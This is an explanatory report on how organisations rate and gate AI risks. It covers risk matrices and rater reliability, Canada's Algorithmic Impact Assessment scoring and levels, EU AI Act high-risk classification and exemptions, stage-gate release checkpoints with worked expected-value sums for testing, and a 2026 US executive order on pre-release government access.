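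To fix this, they replace general impressions with 64 factors that people can check, such as how sensitive the data are and whether anyone has tested for bias. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each relevant factor. A possible leak of very sensitive, very valuable data about many users has three factors, so its severity is at least 4.

Counting factors makes it easier to see where a rating came from, but the team still decides which factors are relevant. The count also gives a minor factor the same weight as a decisive one. For example, a system whose only listed factor is that it could kill somebody would start with a severity of 2, unless an assessor overrode the rule.

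The suggested formula gives the team even more room:

Risk score = likelihood × severity × (1 − control effectiveness/5)

All three ratings run from 1 to 5, so a control effectiveness of 5 reduces any risk score to zero, and even a rating of 1 reduces it by a fifth. For the council's lost claim, with a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 5, a team that rated its checking program at 4 would get a score of 4 × 5 × 0.2 = 4, and the chatbot could go live without a signature. When the council instead estimated how many errors the program would stop, the score was 10. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that organisations still need to test whether the approach improves assessments or reduces incidents.

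### Narrower questions

The psychiatrists disagreed even though they had detailed definitions. Structured tools in other fields have had mixed results. *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, a study of a method for judging the risk of violent extremism, reports an ICC of 0.83 for repeated final judgements. In *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment*, ergonomists used six structured methods to rate the same repetitive work twice, and their weighted kappas ranged from 0.30 to 0.70.

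Asking about something specific may help more. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used seven narrow criteria for chatbot answers to people with signs of psychosis, such as whether the answer validated a delusion. Three language models applied the criteria, and their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75. Comparing models with a human consensus is different from comparing three psychiatrists who rated alone, so the result only suggests that narrow questions are easier. Agreement on individual criteria varied widely, from 0.34 to 1.00.

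Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a fixed form for questions about harm: how many harmful events occur in a given period among certain people or systems exposed in a certain way? The council could ask, "How many households that ask the chatbot about eligibility or deadlines lose a claim each month because of a wrong answer?" This question defines the event, population and period before anyone chooses a number, but it doesn't establish how bad a lost claim is.

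Mengesha and colleagues also let analysts decline to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. Most matrices don't allow this. The council's chatbot had clean test results, but they were consistent with three different likelihood ratings, so "not yet known" would have been a more accurate entry than a 2.

### Scoring alone before discussing

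When assessors discuss a hazard first and record only the agreed score, as in the Indonesian market study, nobody can tell later whether they disagreed. If they score alone first, as in the expert elicitation described earlier, the council has a record of how much their scores differed.

*An Assessment of Human–AI Interaction Capability in the Generative AI Era* offers some evidence that discussion helps raters agree. Six trained raters separately scored the same ten test-takers, with an ICC of 0.756. They then discussed the criteria they had disagreed on most and scored new cases in three pairs, with ICCs of 0.765, 0.851 and 0.916. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement may have had other causes, and the raters were marking a skills test rather than assigning risk scores.

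Averaging separate scores makes the result more stable. The average of the three psychiatrists' severity ratings had an ICC of 0.406, compared with 0.186 for one psychiatrist. Reaching 0.75 would take 14 such psychiatrists by the standard formula, and few organisations could provide that many for every entry in a register. Jafari and colleagues also object that an average of conflicting principles may match nobody's judgement.

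Averaging scores can reverse a decision. Suppose three assessors give the lost claim a severity of 5 and likelihoods of 2, 3 and 3. Their scores are 10, 15 and 15, and two of the three are high enough to bar the chatbot, but the average of 13.3 would allow the director to approve it. The director should see all three scores, and the council needs a rule for when scores fall on different sides of one of its limits, such as using the highest score until someone resolves the difference.

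### Recording reasons and checking outcomes

Written reasons show what kind of disagreement the council has. If one assessor chose a likelihood of 2 because the checking program stops most errors, and another chose 3 because the program has never seen real questions, a further test could settle it. If they disagree about whether a three-week delay is catastrophic, the council's leaders have to decide, because no test will help. Only the interviews revealed why the psychiatrists' scores differed. There is little direct evidence that recording reasons makes ratings more accurate, but it takes little effort and gives a reviewer something definite to question.

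The only way to check an assessor's likelihoods is to compare them with outcomes. One simple method is to square the difference between each forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not) and average the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose one assessor says each day has a 10% chance of a lost claim and another says 40%, and claims are lost on three days out of 30. The first assessor scores 0.09 and the second scores 0.18. After a few months, the council would know whose estimates to trust, provided it finds out about the lost claims.

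Public incident records are a much poorer check. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks in language model applications with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance. Experts ranked the use of language models as weapons 17th, but it ranked 8th in the incident records (plausible range 3rd to 15th). The experts may have been wrong, or such incidents may be reported more often than others.

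The council also can't compare forecasts with outcomes for a system that never goes live. If it checks forecasts only for the systems it releases, it will learn when its assessors were too lenient but not when they were too strict. It could learn about both kinds of error from a trial in which housing officers check every answer before a resident sees it.

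## How questionnaires and legal classes set requirements

An organisation can avoid part of this problem by having staff answer fixed questions about a system, or look up its use on a legal list, instead of estimating an overall likelihood or severity. The answers or the list determine the system's risk level, which is one of a few ordered classes with requirements attached. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire, while the European Union relies mainly on a list.

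### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system starts making administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this also applies to systems that only support an official's decision. If the benefits office were a Canadian federal department, it would probably have to assess its letter-writing model even though a caseworker checks every letter. The council's chatbot might be exempt because it explains rules to residents and doesn't assess their claims, although its mistakes can harm a family just as much.

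The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page last updated in May 2026, gives the maximum score for each area:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
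| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) gives the wording of the questions. Many are factual, such as whether the algorithm is a trade secret or whether it will go on learning in use. Others require staff to judge severity, for example by choosing whether the effects of a decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. None of the risk questions covers how often the system makes mistakes. Departments therefore don't have to estimate an error rate, which is difficult, but two systems can get the same score even if one is wrong a hundred times as often as the other.

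The raw impact score is the total for the six risk areas. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 points or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. With 61 points or fewer it deducts nothing. The result is called the current score, and its percentage of the maximum raw score determines the level:

| Level | Current score | Expected effect of the decision |
|---|---|---|
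| I | 0% to 25% | little or none, reversible and brief |
| II | 26% to 50% | moderate, likely reversible and short-term |
| III | 51% to 75% | high, hard to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76% to 100% | very high, irreversible and perpetual |

The level descriptions concern a decision's effects on people, but the score also counts many other things. A system with the maximum points for impact and none for anything else would score 52 points, or 31%, and land in Level II. Such a system is unrealistic, but the weights also matter in less extreme cases. A project with the worst possible answers in every section except data would score 114 points, or 67%, and could not reach Level IV. A project with no points for impact could still score 69% and be classed as high-impact.

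Not knowing an answer can also lower the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells staff who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it also gives unknown risks the lowest score. A few questions, including one on whether the training data are biased, have an "unsure" option, and staff who choose it must explain why.

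### One answer near a cut-off

Suppose the benefits office has a raw impact score of 98 and a mitigation score of 61. It then decides to keep an audit trail of the model's drafts, an answer worth one point in this example.

| | Without the audit trail | With the audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 98 | 98 |
| Mitigation score | 61 (79.2%) | 62 (80.5%) |
| Deduction | 0 | 14.7 |
| Current score | 98 | 83.3 |
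| Share of 169 | 58.0% | 49.3% |
| Level | III | II |

The audit trail hardly justifies a deduction of nearly 15 points, though it may be worth having. The office got no deduction until its safeguards reached 62 points, and further points would not increase it. The deduction changes the level only for raw scores a little above a boundary, roughly 26% to 29%, 51% to 58% and 76% to 88%. At other scores, a department can add or drop safeguards without changing its level.

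The published ranges also leave small gaps. A current score of 85 (50.3%) or 86 (50.9%) falls between Level II and Level III unless the tool rounds it, and the guidance has no rounding rule.

### What each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches requirements to the levels. These are the main ones in the 2023 edition:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
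|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | none | at least one expert, or a journal article | as Level II | at least two experts, or a journal article |
| Notice to the public | none | plain-language notice | notice and published details of the system | as Level III |
| Human involvement | not required | not required | a person makes the final decision | as Level III |
| Approval | none | none | deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

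The deputy head is usually a department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. In the example, the audit trail would therefore remove the requirements for the deputy head's approval, published details of the system and a human decision-maker. This is a particular problem for the benefits office. Its residual risk was low only because caseworkers checked the letters, and once the project is in Level II, nothing in the table requires the office to keep the caseworkers.

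The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the requirements for approvals and a human decision-maker at the upper levels. It added public notice at Level I, made the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme responsible for approving Level I and II systems, and no longer accepted a journal article as a substitute for expert review. It also required that people be able to override the system at every level. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed governance framework for Canadian organisations, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. It also lists an independent audit as a Level IV requirement, but neither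 the 2023 edition nor the draft includes one.

All of these requirements are procedural. They specify who must review a system and who must approve it, but they contain no acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of wrong refusals. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary committee that people implementing it had looked for the standard they needed to meet and that nobody had developed one.

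### Evidence on the Canadian tool

Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The directive had applied to new systems since April 2020 and, according to *SCITUS*, it covers about 400 federal institutions. The count seems low. It could mean that few systems make or support decisions about people, that departments publish late, or that some never publish. Finding out which would require a list of the systems that should have an assessment.

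Canada's new AI Register is a step towards such a list. The government compiled the first version partly from the assessments themselves and partly from answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. Comparing the register with the assessments might therefore reveal missing assessments. The comparison would have to exclude the many registered systems that aren't involved in decisions about people.

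The spread over the four levels is also unclear. The Open Government Portal lists assessments for disability benefits, privately sponsored refugees and a border reporting app, among others. Three published results are at the lower levels:

- An employment insurance tool had a raw score of 30 and was in Level I, according to an assessment published by the Government of Canada.
- An immigration tool had a raw score of 52 and was in Level II, according to IRCC (2023), the immigration department.
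- An AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases was also in Level II, according to PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, from the public works department.

Three cases are too few to estimate how the others are distributed. The employment insurance tool and the immigration tool each had the same raw and current scores, so neither received the 15% deduction.

Those scores come from older versions of the questionnaire, so they can't be divided by 169. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, gives these figures as the maximum scores, but they must be question counts, because the immigration tool scored 52 and 35.

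The rules on timing are stricter than they were. Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of design, when the answers can still affect what they build, and again just before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication, along with peer review, among the directive's challenges and risks. In 2022 the Secretariat recommended that departments publish the assessment and finish the peer review before a system starts operating, and the 2023 edition of the directive requires both. An assessment published after launch can still help someone challenge a decision, but it comes too late to prevent a bad release.

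The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to increase and verify departments' compliance. It proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and sign a report confirming that the system meets the directive. This suggests that the Secretariat had no routine way to check whether departments complied. A signed report gives it someone to hold responsible, but that person also runs the programme and may have promised ministers that the system will be ready on time.

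None of this shows whether the questionnaire makes systems safer. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the AI Register, observes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. A better test would be to compare the design-phase answers with the final ones and check whether the system itself changed or only its description.

### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

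The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and places others in a high-risk class. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, explains the two routes into that class. Under Article 6(1), AI can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as the one on lifts. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in biometrics, education and employment, and the assessment of people's eligibility for public benefits.

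Under the EU AI Act, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, compares the system's intended purpose with a list of high-risk uses instead of calculating a score. If the system is high-risk, the provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and transparency, and show that the system conforms to them. The compliance software company Dastra stresses that a high-risk classification is not a prohibition. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy most Annex III systems. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, which determines a system's class, this assessment follows classification, and the class determines who must carry it out.

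### How a provider may conclude that it is not

A provider can still decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
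- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their finances, health or behaviour. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market.

Whether the benefits office's model is exempt depends on what it does. If a caseworker has already decided the claim and the model only writes the decision up as a clear letter, the provider has a good case for an exemption. If the model reads the file and works out whether the claimant qualifies, it is assessing eligibility, and probably profiling the claimant too. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post on the European Commission's guidelines, reports that providers should read the four conditions narrowly and cannot obtain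 an exemption just by requiring human involvement, so adding a caseworker at the end is not enough.

EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also use that oversight to take a system out of the high-risk class. This is a sensible rule, because a caseworker with 200 letters to check may approve them all. In a risk matrix, by contrast, a team can lower the likelihood by adding the same caseworker.

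FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, fears that the exemption could still become a loophole. Even simple tasks such as handling files can affect people's rights if the results are inaccurate. For example, if a program does the seemingly preparatory task of sorting claims into "complete" and "incomplete" and marks a family's complete claim as incomplete, the family may wait weeks for its money. The provider would have to show that such mistakes pose no significant risk, which means assessing their likelihood and severity, and the list was supposed to avoid that assessment.

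Classification can also be unclear before anyone considers an exemption. If the council's chatbot only explains the general rules on housing support, it probably isn't assessing anyone's eligibility. If it asks about a family's income and tells them they don't qualify, it arguably is. A change to its instructions could therefore move the same chatbot from one class to another. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) should settle some of these cases and have a separate passage on human involvement, but they appeared only in May 2026.

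The Act originally set the high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2027 for those covered by product law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Lists compared with scores

A list makes the result easier to predict than a scoring system, under which a company might not know its result until it has answered the last question. With a list, a company that plans to sell software for ranking job applicants can tell before writing any code that it will probably face the high-risk duties. It can budget for them, and its customers can ask for the required documents.

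It is also hard to argue that a listed use belongs in a lower risk class. A team could rate the council's chatbot anywhere from rare to almost certain to cause a lost claim, depending on whether it counted by the answer or by the month. That choice would not take a system off the Annex III list, and neither would 3,000 tests without a failure, although a provider might use such tests to support its claim that the system poses no significant risk.

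However, a system's legal class reveals little about how dangerous it is. A model that assesses eligibility for a small local grant is in the same class as one that does so for a national disability benefit. The Canadian questionnaire can distinguish between them because it asks how long the effects last, how serious they are and what proportion of clients the system will affect. But it doesn't ask for the number of clients, so the answer on proportion is the same for a local scheme and a national one if both run every claim through their models.

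A list also covers only the uses its writers thought of. The Commission must review each year whether Annex III needs changing, but a harmful new use remains outside the class until lawmakers add it. This is a particular problem for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot list everything that customers will do with them. Ziosi and colleagues argue that assessors must consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and they find that most organisations don't systematically list ways people could misuse their systems. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which a code of practice sets out in more detail.

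A list seems the better starting point for deciding which systems need serious attention, because it doesn't depend on estimates that a project team has reason to skew. But it is a poor guide to what to fix. The benefits office would still need its own estimates of wrong refusals to decide whether to spend money on better data or more caseworkers.

### Answers chosen to fit a boundary

Any cut-off gives people a reason to score just below it. A Canadian department whose system is rated Level II instead of Level III doesn't need its deputy head's approval, and it may save the salaries of the people who would have made the final decisions. The official responsible for the programme is also responsible for completing the questionnaire that sets the level.

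Staff could easily adjust their answers to get the score they want. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* notes that the tool calculates the score as they fill in the form. An older online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, invited staff to use it as many times as they needed and did not store their answers. A team could use repeated attempts to see which design would be safer, or to find out which answer to change.

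Suppose the benefits office describes the effects of a wrong refusal as difficult to reverse and scores 87 points, or 51.5%, with no deduction. If "likely reversible" is worth three points less, choosing it would lower the score to 84, or 49.7%, and move the project to Level II. Both answers are defensible, because most claimants get their money back on appeal but a few may have lost their home by then. The office could reach Level II without lying, and a reviewer who saw only the final form would have no reason to suspect anything.

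This shows that departments could manipulate the tool, but it isn't evidence that any have. An unusual number of scores just below 25%, 50% and 75% would suggest manipulation, but 22 assessments, made with different versions of the questionnaire, are too few to reveal this pattern.

Peer review is a partial defence against understated risks. The draft amendments would have peer reviewers examine the questionnaire as well as the system. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review only for projects in Levels 2, 3 and 4, so a project that understates its risks enough to be placed in Level 1 avoids the reviewers who might have noticed.

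In the EU, a provider has no score to adjust, but it can choose how to describe its product. It might describe a tool that ranks job applicants as one that prepares files for a recruiter. This is harder to hide than an adjusted score because the description also appears in the instructions and sales material. A provider that promises customers faster hiring decisions will struggle to convince a regulator that its tool doesn't influence those decisions. But the provider makes the initial classification itself, and a regulator may never ask to see it.

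Moving the cut-off doesn't help, since people can aim for the new one. Keeping every version of the answers would be more useful, because a reviewer could see that "difficult to reverse" became "likely reversible" the day before approval. A government could also attach the most important requirements to individual answers. If any answer of "difficult to reverse" or "irreversible" meant that a person had to make the final decision, staff could no longer remove the caseworker by adding an audit trail worth one point. They could still understate how hard the decision is to reverse, but they would have to defend that answer on its own.

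## Checkpoints from proposal to release

A careful answer in a questionnaire protects people only if someone has to act on it before the project continues, and a checkpoint creates that obligation. The usual form of checkpoint comes from product development, where *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented it as a new tool for managing new products.

### The parts of a checkpoint

*The Stage-Gate Model*, a more recent overview by Cooper, describes a gate as having three components: deliverables, criteria and outputs. The project team brings deliverables that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as test results and a budget. Senior managers, the "gatekeepers", judge the project against set criteria, then choose go, kill, hold or recycle (send the work back for improvement). The gatekeepers control the money and staff for the next stage, so a project can't continue without them. If they choose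 go, they also settle the budget, the timetable and the date of the next gate.

Cooper, who owns the Stage-Gate trademark in Canada, credits the method with shorter development times, often by 30%. That is no evidence that gates prevent harm. The criteria concern whether a product is ready and what it is worth to the business, so an AI checkpoint needs a further criterion for harm to other people. The council's checkpoint before it releases its housing chatbot might have these parts:

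- evidence: the answers to 3,000 test questions, the risk register with its ranges, and a count of the errors that the checking program missed
- criteria: no risk with a score of 15 or more, and no unlawful discrimination
- decider: the housing director, who can refuse the money and staff to run the service
- outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, wait for repairs or better evidence, or stop
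- record: the decision, the reasons, any objections, and the exact version of the chatbot that the director approved

The law seldom sets the criteria for passing a checkpoint. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols but does not specify them. The article applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Whoever makes the decision therefore has to settle how much evidence is enough, preferably before seeing any.

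The criteria also have to cover the system as a whole, because releasing the chatbot means accepting all its risks together. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers mostly decide whether each separate risk is acceptable and often have no stated rule for the total risk. One rule from older industries, "globally at least equivalent", accepts a risk if the organisation has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The chatbot would meet this rule if it caused three families a month to lose their claims but shortened the phone queue enough to save four others from missing a deadline. The council might still object that the harm and the benefit fall on different families.

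Some developers and researchers favour a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Unlike a folder of reports, it requires a team to explain how its test results support its conclusion. But safety cases come from mature technologies with well-understood hazards. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

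### Before there is a system to test

At the proposal stage, the council knows what residents ask, what its phone service costs and perhaps how often its staff give wrong advice. It has no evidence about the chatbot itself, but nearly everything is still easy to change. The director can limit the chatbot to office hours and application forms, or choose a different tool.

This is also the time to decide what success would look like. El Filali and Bedar say that waiting until a system is "ready" before evaluating it is one of the most common mistakes. A small, imperfect set of tests is useful early on because failures are easier to isolate and the team can still shape its criteria instead of fitting them to what it has built. For the council, 30 questions from its phone records with agreed answers would be a reasonable start, but they won't reveal risks that arise from people's habits, such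 as residents no longer phoning to check what the chatbot told them.

The next checkpoint comes before the team commits to its data and design. Reviewers can now check whether the housing rules are current and whether the examples include people who write in poor English. Adding a human check is much easier while the design is on paper than after the council has cut the posts. Reviewers can't yet tell how the parts will behave together.

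One of a laboratory's main choices in this phase is which material to leave out of the training data, since reversing that choice later may mean retraining the model. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that filtering can keep a model from acquiring complex scientific knowledge but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A reviewer could therefore give a filter more credit for reducing help with biological weapons than for reducing abusive language. The filter may still make mistakes, and nobody can measure its effect until the model has been trained.

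During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, which engineers also call "checkpoints", though these involve no decision. Testing the copies shows how the model is changing. In an example from El Filali and Bedar, a small model drops 20 points on a standard knowledge test after a change in its data. The drop is a sign that something has broken, whatever the score. The developer can pause, go back to an earlier copy or change the remaining data, though starting from scratch would waste the computing it has already paid for. A test that finds no problems at this stage is weak evidence about the finished model, which may gain abilities later in training or when someone connects it to other software.

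The council has no training checkpoint because it is buying an existing model. At most, it can ask the supplier for results from this phase and refuse to buy without them.

### Testing the finished system

Testing is the first phase that produces direct evidence about the system people will use, provided the testers use the same set-up. A model can fail badly in a test just because the questions are formatted differently from those in its training. The council should therefore test the chatbot together with its instructions, its database of rules and its checking program.

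AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, need to be tested more times. An agent that completes a task correctly 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so one successful demonstration is very weak evidence that it is reliable.

The council can still change the chatbot's instructions, filters and range of topics with little effort, but replacing the underlying model would mean repeating most of the work. The council doesn't yet know how residents will use the answers, or whether the chatbot has failures too rare to have appeared in the tests.

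### Internal use

Many descriptions of the lifecycle go straight from testing to release, with no stage for internal use. *Governing AI Across its Lifecycle*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, has five stages, and "deployment and go-live" comes directly after "development and validation". The example stages in AI Forum NZ's guide, *Formalise AI Lifecycle Controls, Roles & Approval Gates*, also leave out internal use.

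One reason the review before internal use gets omitted is that internal use often has no clear starting date. The developers might try the system first, then give a neighbouring team access, and a month later half the organisation depends on it. No one announces a launch that would prompt a review meeting. The people who would call that meeting may also be those who find the system most useful.

Harm can still start in this phase. A housing officer might consult the chatbot while talking to a resident on the phone, so a family would be relying on its answers while the system is officially in testing. At a laboratory, a model that writes and runs code on the company's own computers could delete data or expose secrets before it has any customers.

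Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for these decisions. They recommend borrowing rules from fields such as research on dangerous pathogens and experimental nuclear reactors. In those fields the danger exists during the research, so it would make no sense to wait until a product launch to apply the rules.

An organisation could set its checkpoint at the first use with real consequences, when the system first handles real cases, acts without approval or influences advice to the public. The evidence at that point is the test results. Internal use then shows how people work with the system and how often they correct it, while permissions are still easy to withdraw. But staff differ from the public. A housing officer will notice a wrong deadline that a family would accept, and few employees will attack the system as a criminal would.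 A month of internal use without problems is therefore only limited evidence that a public release would be safe.

### Release

By the release checkpoint, the decider has more evidence than before but less freedom to act on it, because the council may already have printed the chatbot's address on its letters and ended its phone contract. The money already spent can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect the decision. But the decision should take the closed phone line into account, because stopping the chatbot would now leave residents with no help. Keeping the old service until after the checkpoint costs money, but it means the council can still refuse to release the chatbot.

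Cooper compares development to a game of poker in which the bets get bigger as the players see more cards. The comparison applies to the risk of public harm only if the release is gradual, because opening the chatbot to everyone at once exposes all its users to that risk based on test results alone.

A pilot limits the harm from errors that testing missed. The council's tests could not rule out one lost claim in every 20,000 answers. At that rate, a full release would cause about 15 lost claims in its first month of 300,000 answers. A 30-day pilot with 500 answers a day would cause fewer than one on average. If officers checked all 15,000 answers from the pilot and found no serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The checking would take about 500 hours.

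After the pilot, the council can still easily change who has access and which topics the chatbot covers. It can detect slow effects and the consequences of later updates only by monitoring the chatbot after release.

### When a test is worth having

A test adds value to a checkpoint only if its result can change the decision. Take a system that gains £2 million if it is safe and loses £10 million if it is not, with a 10% chance that it is unsafe. The figures include the gains and losses of everyone affected, and stopping the project gains and loses nothing. Releasing the system untested is worth, on average:

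0.9 × £2 million − 0.1 × £10 million = £0.8 million

A test that catches 80% of unsafe systems reduces the average loss to 0.1 × 0.2 × £10 million, or £0.2 million. If it also wrongly stops 10% of safe systems, the average gain falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × £2 million, or £1.62 million. The average net gain is then £1.42 million.

| Test | Average gain | Average loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | £1.80 million | £1.00 million | £0.80 million |
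| Catches 80% of unsafe systems | £1.62 million | £0.20 million | £1.42 million |
| Catches 30% of unsafe systems | £1.62 million | £0.70 million | £0.92 million |
| Catches 80%, but the decider ignores failures | £1.80 million | £1.00 million | £0.80 million |

The better test is worth up to £620,000 and the weaker one up to £120,000. If the test caught fewer than 18% of unsafe systems, stopping every system that failed it would be worse than not testing, because the false alarms would cost more than the test saved. If the decision-maker ignores failures, the organisation wastes what it paid for the test.

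The decider should stop if the system fails the better test, even though a failure doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. Out of 100 systems like this one, eight of the ten unsafe ones and nine of the 90 safe ones would fail, so a system that fails has a 47% chance of being unsafe. Releasing a system is worthwhile on average only if that chance is below one in six, because it takes five safe releases to offset one unsafe one.

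With other figures, the same test can have no effect on the decision. If only 2% of systems were unsafe before testing, a failure would raise the chance that a system was unsafe to 14%, and release would still be the better choice on average. If instead an unsafe release cost £100 million, even a system that had passed would have a 2.4% chance of losing that amount, which outweighs the likely gain. The decider should then refuse release whatever the result, unless someone devises a better test.

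These sums also show the advantage of being able to delay a release. The better test wrongly stops 9% of safe systems. If a closer investigation could identify these systems so that they could be released after a delay costing £200,000 each, the average value would rise from £1.42 million to £1.58 million, before subtracting the cost of the investigation.

Few organisations know what share of unsafe systems their tests catch. The council could make a rough estimate by giving its testers several versions of the chatbot with deliberate faults, such as last year's benefit rates, and counting how many they reject. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the estimate would probably be too high.

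### Who decides

Suppose the housing department would receive the whole £2 million gain but bear only £1 million of the £10 million loss, with residents bearing the rest. After a failed test, releasing the chatbot would be worth −£3.65 million to everyone combined but +£0.59 million to the department. A director who calculated correctly but considered only the department's budget would therefore release it.

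Cooper's gatekeepers can stop a project, but they also stand to benefit from its success. The council could give a veto to someone whose budget and career don't depend on the chatbot, such as the council's chief lawyer. That person will know less about housing and will have to rely on the project team for evidence, so the veto is much stronger if they can also choose some of the test questions or order further tests.

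A veto is also weak if the project team can take a refusal to a chief executive who has already promised a launch date. AI Forum NZ advises organisations to assign an approver to each stage and to make sure teams know when to refer a problem upwards. The council could add that anyone who overrules a refusal must write down why, so that there is a record of the objection.

### Conditions and deadlines

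Conditional approval is useful when the remaining doubt concerns one part of a system. The director could let the chatbot answer questions about forms now, and questions about eligibility only after the checking program passes another test. Or the director could approve the whole chatbot for 60 days on condition that officers check 200 answers a week.

If a condition must be met before a risky feature is turned on, the feature stays off until the team has done the work. A condition to be met after release depends on people following through when they are no longer under pressure to do so. If the officers are busy and check only 50 answers, the chatbot continues to run unless somebody intervenes. The director can prevent this by making the approval expire after 60 days unless the team shows that it has met the condition. Each condition also needs a named owner and a measurable result, both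 of which are missing from "Continue to improve accuracy."

Deadlines can weaken a checkpoint before the meeting starts. Cooper treats customer research as work that a team must do even when time is short. Safety tests need the same protection, because a shortened test can look just as good as a full one. If the council cuts its 3,000 questions to 300 and finds no serious errors, it can still report "no serious errors found". But the upper limit on the error rate will be ten times as high, which allows for up to 100 serious errors a day.

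A deadline may also lead the decider to overrule bad results. If a decider with the better test releases half the systems that fail it, chosen no better than at random, the value falls from £1.42 million to £1.11 million, which removes half the benefit of testing. A more realistic timetable would help more than a reminder to respect the results. If a test takes three weeks and the launch is four weeks away, there is no time to repair a fault and test again, so the decider must either release a faulty system or miss the date. Planning time for one repair and one repeat test would give the decider the option of fixing the fault and still launching on schedule.

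### Government access before release in the United States

In 2026 the US government became an outside decider for a few frontier models, though its initial arrangement left the release decision to the companies. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

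Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer could also work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day period, according to TechTarget. The order provides for evidence and a threshold, but it gives nobody the power to refuse a release, and it states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Because the access period is tied to release outside the company, a developer could use a model internally for months before the period began.

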